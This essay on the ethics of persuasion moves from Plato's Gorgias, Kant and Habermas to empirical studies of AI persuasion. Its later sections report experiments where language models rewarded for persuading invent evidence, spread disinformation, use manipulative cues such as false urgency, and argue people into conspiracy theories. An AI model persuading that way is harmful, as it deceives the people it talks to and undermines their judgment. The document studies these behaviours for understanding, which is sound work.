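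These cases aren't equally strong. The tyrant's judge is about to do something wicked, and has perhaps lost his claim to an honest answer. The jury trying the general has done nothing wrong. Its job is to decide whether he is guilty, and the orator has decided for it that the war matters more. The orator could have admitted that the general was guilty and asked the jurors to spare him for the sake of the war, but his lie keeps them from considering that choice.

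If we judge speakers by their aims, we will struggle to object to a surgeon's friend who terrifies a patient into an operation, because his aim of keeping the patient alive is good. We will also struggle to object to speakers who merely believe that their aims are good, which probably includes most demagogues.

Augustine shows that the view doesn't have to allow such means. In *On Lying* he argues that a Christian may not lie even to save a life, and praises Firmus, a bishop who was hiding a fugitive. When the emperor's officers came for the man, Firmus told them he would neither lie nor betray him, and he kept silent under torture. Few people would go as far as Augustine. But the rule against lying doesn't come from the aim of saving the fugitive, which someone willing to lie for him would share. It is a separate limit on means, and a theory of good rhetoric apparently needs one.

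### Socrates as the test case

Socrates says that his speeches aim at what is best, not what is most pleasant. If a good aim is enough to make someone a good rhetorician, then Socrates should be one even if he uses the questionable methods that scholars have found in the *Gorgias*.

In *Seeking Justice in Plato's Gorgias*, Wallace discusses strange advice that Socrates gives Polus (480e–481a). Since punishment improves people, Socrates says, anyone who has to harm an enemy should use rhetoric to get him acquitted. This applies only if the enemy has not wronged the speaker himself, and Socrates doesn't say what to do if he has. Wallace thinks Socrates is deliberately vague so that listeners can imagine suing a thief who robs them without noticing that this conflicts with his argument. If so, Socrates is soothing his audience and hiding a weak point, although he claims to welcome refutation.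 But this reading relies heavily on one clause in a passage that the classicist E.R. Dodds called a comic fantasy, where an omission need not be deliberate.

Other examples are harder to explain away. Socrates complains that Polus makes long speeches, then makes longer ones himself. He tells Polus that calling witnesses proves nothing, but soon says that everyone in the world shares his own view. At 507c, he argues that a good man does well and that whoever does well is happy. Renaud notes that the Greek for "does well", like the English, can mean either acting rightly or prospering. Callicles would never have granted that people who act rightly always prosper, but the ambiguity lets Socrates move from one to the other. Lamb, the translator, suggests in a note that the apparent quibble points to a real dependence of happiness on virtue, but the pun doesn't show that this dependence exists.

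Socrates also uses shame. When Callicles says that happiness means satisfying one's desires, Socrates asks whether this includes the life of a catamite, which Athenians thought disgraceful (494e). Callicles is shocked by the question. Wallace counts this as emotional manipulation, but it is also a fair counterexample. Callicles' embarrassment is evidence that he finds that life shameful, and so doesn't really believe that all satisfied desires are equally good.

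Wallace and Renaud both conclude that Socrates practises a just form of rhetoric. Wallace thinks Socrates' methods are indistinguishable in practice from those of the speakers he attacks, but that the aim of moving people towards justice justifies them. Renaud thinks Socrates' conversation is true rhetoric, which can discipline people by frustrating desires that flattery would satisfy. He allows that sometimes only intention separates the philosopher from the sophist. Wallace also reports that Marina McCoy sees a larger difference between the two and credits Socrates with wisdom, goodwill and frank speech.

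If only intention separates Socrates from a popular speaker, Callicles will have trouble telling the difference, because he can't see Socrates' intentions. He knows that Socrates has embarrassed him and played on a double meaning, and he has already accused Socrates of behaving like a popular speaker. A good aim may be a reason for us to admire Socrates, but it gives Callicles no reason to accept the argument at 507c. If he did accept it, his belief might be true, but he would hold it because of a pun.

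### The failure with Callicles

Callicles is still unconvinced when the dialogue ends. Arieti asks what Socrates' victory in the debate is worth if it makes his fellow citizens worse and leads them to despise philosophy.

Aristotle would say that a speaker can argue well and lose. The noble orator can make much the same defence, since Socrates describes him as trying to improve people and doesn't say that he must succeed. The failure is more serious under the *Phaedrus*'s conditions, because an orator who knows which speech suits which soul should have found one that suited Callicles, or seen that none would. Renaud replies that Callicles breaks the rules of discussion and is one of the incurable souls described in the closing myth. That would excuse Socrates, but it doesn't fit well with his prediction that more discussion would persuade Callicles. Socrates seems to think that Callicles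 can be cured and that he hasn't yet found how to do it.

Socrates is less patient with other people's failures than with his own. When the Athenians turned on Pericles, he says, Pericles was to blame (515d–516d), just as a herdsman is a bad one if he takes over gentle animals and they end up kicking him. He adds that no city ever unjustly ruins a man who leads it (519b–c). The same argument could be used against Socrates, since he claimed to practise the true art of politics on the Athenians and they later put him to death. He could answer that he never led the city and only talked to some of the people in it. He could also say that he was trying to make them better, but Pericles might have said the same.

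## The case for judging a technique by how it works on the listener

If Socrates had won Callicles over with a pun, Callicles could later have complained about how his mind was changed, even if Socrates meant well and the conclusion was true. Many modern philosophers judge persuasion on the same grounds. They think a technique is acceptable if it engages the listener's judgment and objectionable if it bypasses that judgment, whatever the speaker wants. On this view, a devoted surgeon who tricks his patient into an operation has done something wrong as a speaker, while a greedy surgeon who explains it clearly has not.

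If a technique should be judged by how it works on the listener, we can evaluate persuasive rhetoric separately from the goal of winning an audience over, because we can criticise a technique without knowing why anyone used it. But defenders of this view have to explain what it means for a technique to work through someone's judgment, and they have done so in several ways.

### Kant on winning people over before they can judge

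In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790, §53), Immanuel Kant objects to oratory, the art of persuading people by beautiful illusion, because it wins them over before they have had a chance to judge and so takes away their freedom. He wouldn't recommend it for either the law court or the pulpit. He has nothing against eloquence, by which he means speaking clearly and well. He also considers poetry honest by comparison, because a poet openly offers to entertain the imagination.

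Kant does not accept Quintilian's defence that a good man may mislead a jury for a good purpose. He says that an art of using people's weaknesses deserves no respect, however good the speaker's purposes are. Even if the listeners then do the right thing, he thinks that doing it for the wrong reason corrupts them.

In a footnote, Kant says that reading the speeches of Roman orators and modern preachers always left him with an unpleasant feeling. Such speakers, he says, move people like machines to a judgment that must lose its weight when they reflect calmly. This suggests testing a speech by whether listeners would still agree with it once they are calm. Suppose Gorgias's patient consents to surgery in tears. If he would still consent the next morning, when he is calm and has the same facts, then perhaps the speech only hurried him towards his own decision.

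However, a patient who has believed a well-made lie will still believe it later. A better test is whether he would stand by his decision if he also knew how Gorgias had persuaded him.

Kant may disagree with Aristotle less than he seems to. Kant admires a speaker who knows his subject, has a lively imagination and cares about what is good, whom he calls the good man skilled in speaking. (This is Cato's phrase, though Kant credits it to Cicero.) Much of what Aristotle teaches as rhetoric would be useful to such a speaker.

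### Habermas on agreement and success

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a similar distinction in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In strategic action, a speaker chooses his words for their effect on other people's decisions. In communicative action, he makes claims that the listener is free to reject, and he acts on them only if they reach an agreement.

Habermas thinks that anyone who speaks seriously claims that what he says is true, that it is appropriate for him to say it, and that he means it. Suppose Gorgias tells the patient that he ought to have the operation. The patient can ask whether it will work, what business it is of Gorgias's, and whether Gorgias really thinks so or is just helping his brother. Gorgias has to answer if he is acting communicatively, even if the patient then refuses the operation, but if he is acting strategically, he answers only when doing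 so helps him get the patient's consent.

Strategic action can be open, as when someone makes a threat or haggles over a price, or it can be concealed. Concealed strategic action works only because the listener mistakes it for communicative action. The patient believes Gorgias because people who give advice usually mean it. Habermas concludes that the deceptive use of language is parasitic on the honest use.

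Habermas's distinction explains what a deceived listener can complain about, but it depends on the speaker's attitude, which the listener can't see. It also makes most conversations hard to classify. A conscientious doctor wants her patient to consent, and wants that consent to rest on an understanding of the risks. He can say she is acting communicatively as long as she would accept a refusal, but she may still have planned what to mention first.

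### Trying to win within the rules

The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser treat people like this doctor as the normal case. From the late 1990s they developed the idea of strategic manoeuvring, which means trying to win an argument while following the rules of reasonable discussion. The rules come from an ideal model in which two people try to settle a disagreement on its merits. Among other things, an arguer mustn't stop the other person from raising doubts, misrepresent their view, or treat something as agreed when it isn't. The arguer must defend a claim if asked, and give it up if the defence fails.

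Within these rules an arguer may choose everything for effect. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser distinguish how he selects from the available points, how he adapts to the audience, and how he words his argument. If he breaks a rule to be more effective, they say that his manoeuvring has derailed, and this is how they explain fallacies. Plato's argument about winning needed amending to allow for an advocate who wants to win but won't lie, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser's rules are in effect a code for such an advocate.

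One of van Eemeren and Houtlosser's examples is a 1980s advertisement in which the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds advised young people not to smoke. The company's reasons were that smoking is an adult custom and has become controversial, and it didn't mention disease. They argue that the company chose reasons that would hardly put off a teenager. If they are right, the company argued for a true conclusion in a way meant to fail.

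A speaker can adapt to an audience without tricking it. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) starts from the fact that two reasonable people can see the same evidence and move further apart, because they disagree about how much to trust it. A mathematical model and 3,051 debates from an internet forum support the paper's claim that persuasion in such cases requires agreement on these background assumptions. A speaker who finds out what his listeners take for granted may therefore help them reason, though people who use a forum to have their views challenged are probably unusually willing to reason.

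### What counts as rational persuasion

Writers on medical ethics usually divide influence into rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* explains that "manipulation" in this scheme means everything between reasoning and force, which is a vague definition. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* cites Wilkinson's narrower definition, that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks manipulators always induce a mistake, such as giving a consideration more weight than it deserves.

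Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, define the acceptable-looking alternative. A speaker rationally persuades a listener to adopt an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if:

1. the speaker brings it about that the listener adopts the attitude;
2. the speaker does so only by giving the listener reasons for it;
3. the listener adopts it because he recognises at least some of those reasons;
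4. the speaker intends all of this.

They define a reason as a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so a false statement doesn't give one. The speaker must also state the reason openly. Bribes and threats don't qualify, because they give the listener an incentive to adopt an attitude without giving any evidence for it.

Condition 3 excludes lucky accidents. Suppose you call a friend and tell her to replace her old phone because it is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she notices how bad the call sounds and decides to buy a new phone. You gave her reasons and she did what you wanted, but your reasons didn't persuade her.

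This definition doesn't separate persuasion from the wish to persuade. Condition 1 requires the speaker to succeed, condition 4 requires him to intend to, and Mitchell and Douglas say that someone who discusses a subject without favouring any view isn't persuading. Conditions 2 and 3 only limit how the speaker may succeed. So judging techniques by how they work on the listener helps us evaluate persuasion but not define it.

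Mitchell and Douglas also argue that rational persuasion can be wrong. In one of their examples, Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and isn't sure what to do. Alice, who barely knows her, immediately gives her excellent reasons for one option. Bertha may choose on the basis of those reasons, but Alice has pushed her to decide before she could think about it herself. Alice's technique was fine, but she was wrong to use it at that moment on someone she barely knew.

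### Does a technique work better for the truth?

All these tests depend on what happens in the listener's mind, which is hard to observe. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggests a test that doesn't depend on this in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He calls a technique a symmetric weapon if it works equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. Violence is an obvious example, since bad people can fight as well as good people.

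Alexander thinks emotional rhetoric is symmetric too, because it worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler. He says the same of documentaries. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man cured of asbestos-related cancer by research the company paid for. If the film-makers are equally good, he expects both films to be equally convincing. He considers logical debate asymmetric, at least when everyone is honest and intelligent, because the side that is right can find better evidence. He says people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence, though he doesn't tell anyone to give them up.

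An experiment can test this by comparing how much a technique raises agreement with a true claim and with a false one. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) did this with 5,121 people in five European countries. Each participant read four true and four false statements about the climate, some plain and some using one of seven techniques, and rated their agreement on a six-point scale.

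None of the seven techniques gave true claims an advantage. Citing unnamed experts made little difference to agreement with true claims but raised agreement with false ones by about 0.17 points. Presenting only two options lowered agreement with true claims by about 0.11 points and raised it with false ones by about 0.09. Emotionally loaded language lowered agreement with both by about 0.11 points. Name-calling also lowered agreement with both, but more so for true claims.

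These effects are small compared with the effect of truth, since people rated true claims about 1.2 points higher than false ones. Ratings of true claims also had less room to rise, and the statements with techniques were about 50% longer than the plain ones. The result for experts needs particular care because saying that renowned climate scientists support a false claim is usually a lie about the scientists, while saying they support a true one gives readers relevant information that many already have. So the experiment shows that people should be wary of unnamed experts, but not that speakers should stop citing real ones.

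Alexander's test also differs from Kant's. A drug that made people believe every true statement they heard and no false ones would be a perfectly asymmetric weapon, but Kant would strongly object to it. In practice the two tests often agree, because people mainly tell true claims from false ones by weighing evidence.

### Four techniques at the bedside

Suppose Gorgias can use any of four techniques on his reluctant patient. Alexander's test is whether the same technique would serve a quack, and the last column of the table gives the result for each.

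| Technique | Does it give the patient a reason? | Can he still weigh it? | Would it serve a quack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vivid story about one recovery | Yes, but a weak one | Usually | Yes, if he has one survivor |
| A frightening description of the disease | Yes, if it is accurate | Only if he isn't too frightened | Yes, if the disease is deadly or he lies |
| Praise of the patient's courage | Rarely | Perhaps, but there is little to weigh | Yes |
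| Five true facts, all on one side | Yes, five | Yes, but the other facts are missing | Yes, if he has five |

The story might be about a baker in the next street who screamed under the hot iron and was back at his oven within a month. It shows that patients can survive the operation, but is little evidence of how many do. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would let Gorgias choose the baker for effect, as long as he answers honestly when the patient asks about the others. Noggle would worry that the patient will give one case too much weight because he can picture the baker. Whether he does depends on the other cases, since the story helps him take a true statistic seriously if most patients recover, but misleads him if most die.

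Fear is harder to judge because it can either correct a mistake or cause one. A patient who tells himself that his wound will heal underestimates the danger, and an accurate description may frighten him just enough to change that. But if Gorgias keeps frightening him until he would agree to anything, the patient can no longer take in that the operation might also kill him. Aristotle's test of relevance can't easily separate these cases, but a listener-based test can, at least roughly. Gorgias could ask the patient what the risks of the operation are, and if he can't name them, he isn't ready to consent.

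Praise does worst, because a remark like "A man as brave as you won't mind the iron" contains no evidence that the operation works. If the patient's good name depends on his saying yes, the praise resembles a bribe, which Mitchell and Douglas don't count as giving a reason. Some praise does provide evidence, though. If Gorgias reminds the patient that he got through a worse operation last year, the remark is flattering, but it is also evidence that he can bear this one.

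### True facts chosen to win

The fourth technique is the hard case. Suppose Gorgias names five people who had the operation and recovered, and says where they live. What he says is true, each recovery is a reason to consent, he states that reason openly, and the patient consents because of it. Gorgias has met all four of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions, yet he chose those five people because they would win the patient over.

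Suppose a good surgeon and a bad surgeon have each treated thirty patients, and twenty-four of the good surgeon's patients survived but only six of the bad surgeon's. If somebody picked five of the good surgeon's patients at random, the chance that all five had survived would be about 30 per cent. For the bad surgeon it would be about one in 24,000. Five survivors in a random pick of five would therefore be extremely strong evidence that the surgeon was good, because that result is roughly 7,000 times more likely with the good surgeon than with the bad one.

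But Gorgias looked for five survivors instead of picking names at random, and he could have found five for either surgeon. The patient therefore can't learn from the names which surgeon he has. The names and the facts are the same as before, and only the way Gorgias chose them has changed.

Mitchell and Douglas give two examples of this kind. In one, Daphne knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him, truthfully, that it is a weekday, that the shop is usually open at this time, and that he has talked to several regular customers today and none of them mentioned a closure. In the other, which they take from Claudia Mills, a politician talks about jobs in a conservative working-class area without mentioning gay rights, and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian lobbying group without mentioning his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills thinks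 this is acceptable, since no one can cover every policy in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he leaves these things out to avoid losing votes rather than to save time. They conclude that his persuasion can be rational and still wrong.

Moti Gorin argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) that manipulators don't have to bypass or damage anyone's reasoning, because good reasons are sometimes their most effective tool. They are manipulators because they don't intend their influence to follow the reasons. This might be what is wrong with how Gorgias persuaded the patient, since he would have used an omen if the patient had believed in omens.

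This is persuasive, but it brings back the speaker's aim, which this approach was meant to leave out. Two friends of the surgeon might each name the same five survivors, one sincerely believing that they are typical and the other never having asked whether they are. Gorin can call only the careless friend a manipulator, although the patient hears the same words from both and is equally misled if the surgeon is bad.

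A better solution is to ask what the patient thinks the five names represent. If he takes them for a fair sample, he is badly mistaken, even though everything he has heard is true. If he knows that Gorgias is the doctor's brother and wants the patient to consent, he can discount the names and ask how many other patients there were. Jurors make the same allowance whenever they remember that a litigant is arguing his own case. Selecting facts therefore bypasses the listener's judgment unless he understands how the speaker chose them.

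On this solution, the speaker's aim still matters, but as information the listener needs rather than as a motive to praise or blame. A critic can judge a single fact, or an accurate description of a disease, without knowing what the speaker wanted. But to say what a selection of facts proves, both the critic and the listener need to know how the speaker chose them, and his aim is usually the best guide to that.

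Disclosure doesn't solve the whole problem, because a listener who knows that facts are missing still doesn't have them. Alexander describes tobacco companies that paid for accurate research into other causes of disease, such as asbestos, so that people would concentrate on those. A reader who knew about the funding might have been suspicious, but would still have learned a lot about asbestos and very little about cigarettes.

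### One supplier of arguments

A listener can make up for what one speaker leaves out by asking somebody else, but the philosopher Robin McKenna worries that this may become harder. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) considers what would be wrong with AI systems that persuade people. His main concern would apply even if the systems didn't lie or exploit anyone's weaknesses.

McKenna chooses a favourable case, in which chatbots give genuine arguments for conclusions that their owners accept. Since he assumes the chatbots have no intentions, he treats the people who deploy them as the persuaders. He sees nothing irrational in a person who talks to a chatbot about taxing the rich, thinks over its good arguments and changes his mind. That person is responding to evidence, as he would be if he were talking to a human.

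McKenna worries about the supply of arguments. People can't think of every argument themselves, so they depend on what he calls a marketplace of arguments, supplied by friends, newspapers, universities and others. People take a long time to write and publish a new argument, but a company with a language model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Very few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so those companies could largely decide which arguments people hear, even if they meant well and every argument was sound. He compares the models to sophists because they will produce arguments for either side for whoever asks.

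This is the selection problem on a much larger scale. The patient who hears about five survivors can ask his neighbours about the others. But if the same supplier has also talked to the neighbours, they may know only the same five names. Each conversation could still pass a listener-based test, because the test covers only one listener at a time.

It isn't clear that this will happen. Rival companies may want different conclusions to win, and people can ask a chatbot that argues either side for objections to what they have just heard. But McKenna is right that it wouldn't take superhuman persuasion. When he wrote, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and more recent studies have found models more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade. His argument works either way, because it depends on how many arguments the companies can produce and how few companies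 there are.

McKenna also doubts that rules could settle the matter. Suppose everyone agreed that AI may persuade people only of true things, and only with good arguments. If a health agency then used a chatbot to encourage vaccination, people who distrust the vaccine would say the chatbot was breaking the rule, the agency would say it wasn't, and they would be back to arguing about the vaccine.

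### What current rules forbid

Legislators and AI companies have written rules anyway, and these combine tests of technique, aim and effect. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that meet a series of conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- It has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
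- It thereby causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The words "objective or effect" mean that a company can't escape the ban by saying it meant well. But the requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. A chatbot that tricked people into a dangerous operation could fall under the ban, while one that flattered them into buying slightly overpriced shoes probably wouldn't, although both bypass the customer's judgment. It is also unclear when a one-sided set of true facts would count as a deceptive technique.

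The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its model Claude focuses on technique. It tells Claude not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would allow a truthful description of a disease and rule out most praise. The constitution also defines deception to include false impressions created on purpose through technically true statements or selective framing, which covers the case of the five survivors. Its rule of thumb is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This rule is close to the improved version of Kant's test.

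The constitution's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, which doesn't include a persuasive essay that a user has requested. This is reasonable for the user, who knows he asked for one side of the case. But if he publishes the essay under his own name, his readers may not know that it was written to give only one side.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, starts from the aim. The assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, and examples of steering include concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. The Model Spec allows general political persuasion but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. That rule would limit the model's help to the politician who tailored his speeches.

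Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions, focuses mainly on effects. Since September 2025, it has included a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

### How often manipulation appears and how well it works

Researchers at Google DeepMind have also tried to measure technique and effect separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, which manipulation does by undermining a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then believes or does. They say the AI Act's standard of significant harm wouldn't suit their purposes because experimenters can't ethically cause such harm, small harms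 to many people may add up, and before release developers can reliably observe only a model's behaviour.

Researchers ran nine studies on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had told to argue for one side and use manipulative techniques. Others talked to it with the same kind of goal but with instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. A control group read information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinions, for example by donating part of their payment to what they thought was a real campaign group.

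In the policy conversations, a second language model checked the replies for eight manipulative cues from a catalogue by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024). The cues include appeals to fear and guilt, attacks on outsiders, false promises and false urgency. They appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the first model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal.

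The second figure gives Plato some support, since a model told only to win sometimes used manipulative techniques. But no group talked to a model that had no persuasive goal, so we can't tell how much of the 8.8 per cent would have appeared in ordinary conversation even without the goal.

The extra manipulation made little difference. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. On investment, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already held, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to risk money. On health, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than the other version, which was worse than the cards at strengthening them. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't reliably predict how well they work.

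People were less likely to come round to the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked outsiders or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may have used fear mostly with people who were already resisting, in which case fear wasn't what put them off. Still, these results don't support the idea that a speaker has to frighten people to win them over.

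The eight cues don't include selective use of facts, and everyone in the experiment received one-sided information, including the people who read the cards. If Gorgias had been the model, he could have named his five survivors in every reply, left out everyone who died, and still received a perfect score for avoiding manipulation.

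## Whether training a language model to persuade makes it less truthful

If Plato is right about orators, rewarding a language model for changing people's minds should change which facts it gives them as well as how it words them. If Gorgias is right that persuasion is a neutral skill, a model can get better at it without becoming less accurate. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing how many of a model's claims are true with and without the reward.

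Even if Plato is right, accuracy should suffer only when listeners can't tell true claims from false ones, or don't care.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI became far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, people would lose some of their justification for believing things because of arguments. Someone who finds an argument convincing usually takes this as a sign that its conclusion is true, but it is a poor sign if AI can argue just as convincingly for false conclusions.

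### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The simplest way to make a model more persuasive is to have it write several replies at each turn and send only one of them, without retraining the model. A second model, trained on records of earlier conversations, predicts how much each reply would sway the listener, and the software sends the one with the highest score. Researchers can also train the first model on the chosen replies so that it writes more like them.

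Suppose a model has written three replies to persuade a woman that her city should make its buses free. The first gives six impressive statistics about other cities, three of them false. The second gives five statistics, one of them false. The third gives two correct statistics and admits that many of the new passengers would otherwise have walked.

| Reply | Predicted change in her agreement, out of 100 | Share of claims that are true |
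|---|---|---|
| Six statistics | 9 points | 50% |
| Five statistics | 7 points | 80% |
| Two statistics and an admission | 4 points | 100% |

If the software chooses by persuasion alone, it sends the reply with six statistics. If it first rejects every reply in which fewer than 75% of the claims are true, it sends the reply with five statistics, which lowers the predicted persuasive effect by 2 points. A 90% minimum leaves only the reply with the admission and lowers the predicted effect by 5 points, which is more than half.

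Requiring a minimum level of accuracy doesn't always make replies less persuasive. If the five statistics had been the most persuasive reply, the software would have sent them without the requirement. The loss depends on whether the model can write an accurate reply that is nearly as persuasive as its best false one. Someone also has to check the claims, which is much harder than asking the woman whether she has changed her mind.

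### Experiments with human listeners

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments that included this kind of selection. They involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, usually talked to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings of people who had a persuasive conversation with those of people who did not.

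They then had another model check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. On a sample of messages, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate.

The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Selecting replies this way with two open-source Llama models increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It added only about 0.63 points of persuasion with commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

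The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made the models' claims 4.89 points more accurate but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive. So training on persuasive examples doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful, but accuracy fell under the method that did make the models more persuasive.

Some larger losses in accuracy came from instructions rather than training. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and the most persuasive set told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received these instructions, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

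That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it trained either version, so we can't tell whether training for persuasion caused this apparent trade-off between persuasion and accuracy.

Some of the same researchers compared models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance, and they moved listeners by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The models moved listeners 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In an experiment on charitable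 giving, a model raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade with information but no special training in persuasion. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12, and their advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI disappeared.

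Across 13 groups of human and AI speakers, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Thirteen groups is a small sample, but the listeners' ratings also suggest that accuracy mattered little. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Plato's argument depends on an audience that, like these listeners, has trouble telling true claims from false ones.

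However, some models were more accurate on average than the human speakers and others were far less accurate, although all of them had been told to persuade people with information. The aim of persuading therefore doesn't by itself determine how accurate a model will be. How its developer trained it presumably matters a great deal too.

### Training on simulated audiences

None of the studies so far rewarded a model directly, over many rounds of training, for changing human minds. Researchers usually reward models for persuading simulated listeners instead, because a language model can cheaply play thousands of customers or jurors.

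El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Another language model, playing 20 characters, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the message that most characters preferred. The table gives the results for one version of the training, in which the writing model also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message. They used a separate model to look for messages that misdescribed a product or spread disinformation.

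| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 1 in 60 to 1 in 21. El and Zou describe this as a 188.6% rise, which is correct but sounds more dramatic.

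Llama's social media posts were an exception because they became both more popular and less misleading, so popularity and accuracy don't always conflict. Qwen's sales pitches were another exception. They became more misleading but hardly any more successful, so the made-up claims didn't help much. In one trained model's output, a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In another's, a bombing had killed 80 people, when the figure in the news article was at least 78. The higher number probably didn't make the post more popular, and it looks more like carelessness than a trick.

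Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect in a setting where a model's fabrications are easier to detect. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and made three speeches to a simulated juror, who reported a probability of convicting after each one. The model was rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability.

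When the juror initially put the probability of conviction at 10%, the smaller prosecutor raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps. The number of pieces of evidence it invented also grew, from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when the researchers had them play an estate agent or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained in.

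Wei and colleagues then showed each model a claim it had made up and asked whether it was a true fact about the case. Models made more mistakes on the same claims later in training, and more when they were still playing the prosecutor than when asked outside the role. Sometimes, then, the model couldn't identify its inventions as false, so they weren't always deliberate deception. Socrates feared that a man who keeps adapting to a crowd would end up sharing its tastes. The change in the models is of a different kind, but it also suggests that training to win can affect more than the speeches.

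Simulated jurors are a weak point in this research. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models' judgments of persuasive arguments with what had persuaded people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A simulated juror may therefore be swayed more than a person would be by invented evidence that sounds official. El and Zou did one check with human readers, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, but this doesn't show that people would favor an argument with six invented claims in a murder trial.

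### Arguing people out of and into conspiracy theories

If persuasion depended on falsehood, a model arguing for a true conclusion should be at a disadvantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check, so a model arguing against one was usually arguing for a true conclusion.

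The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theories and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued for them. The standard version lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant for either version. On average, then, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for the truth as when it argued against it, but large changes of mind, of 40 points or more, were more common among people whom it argued out of a theory.

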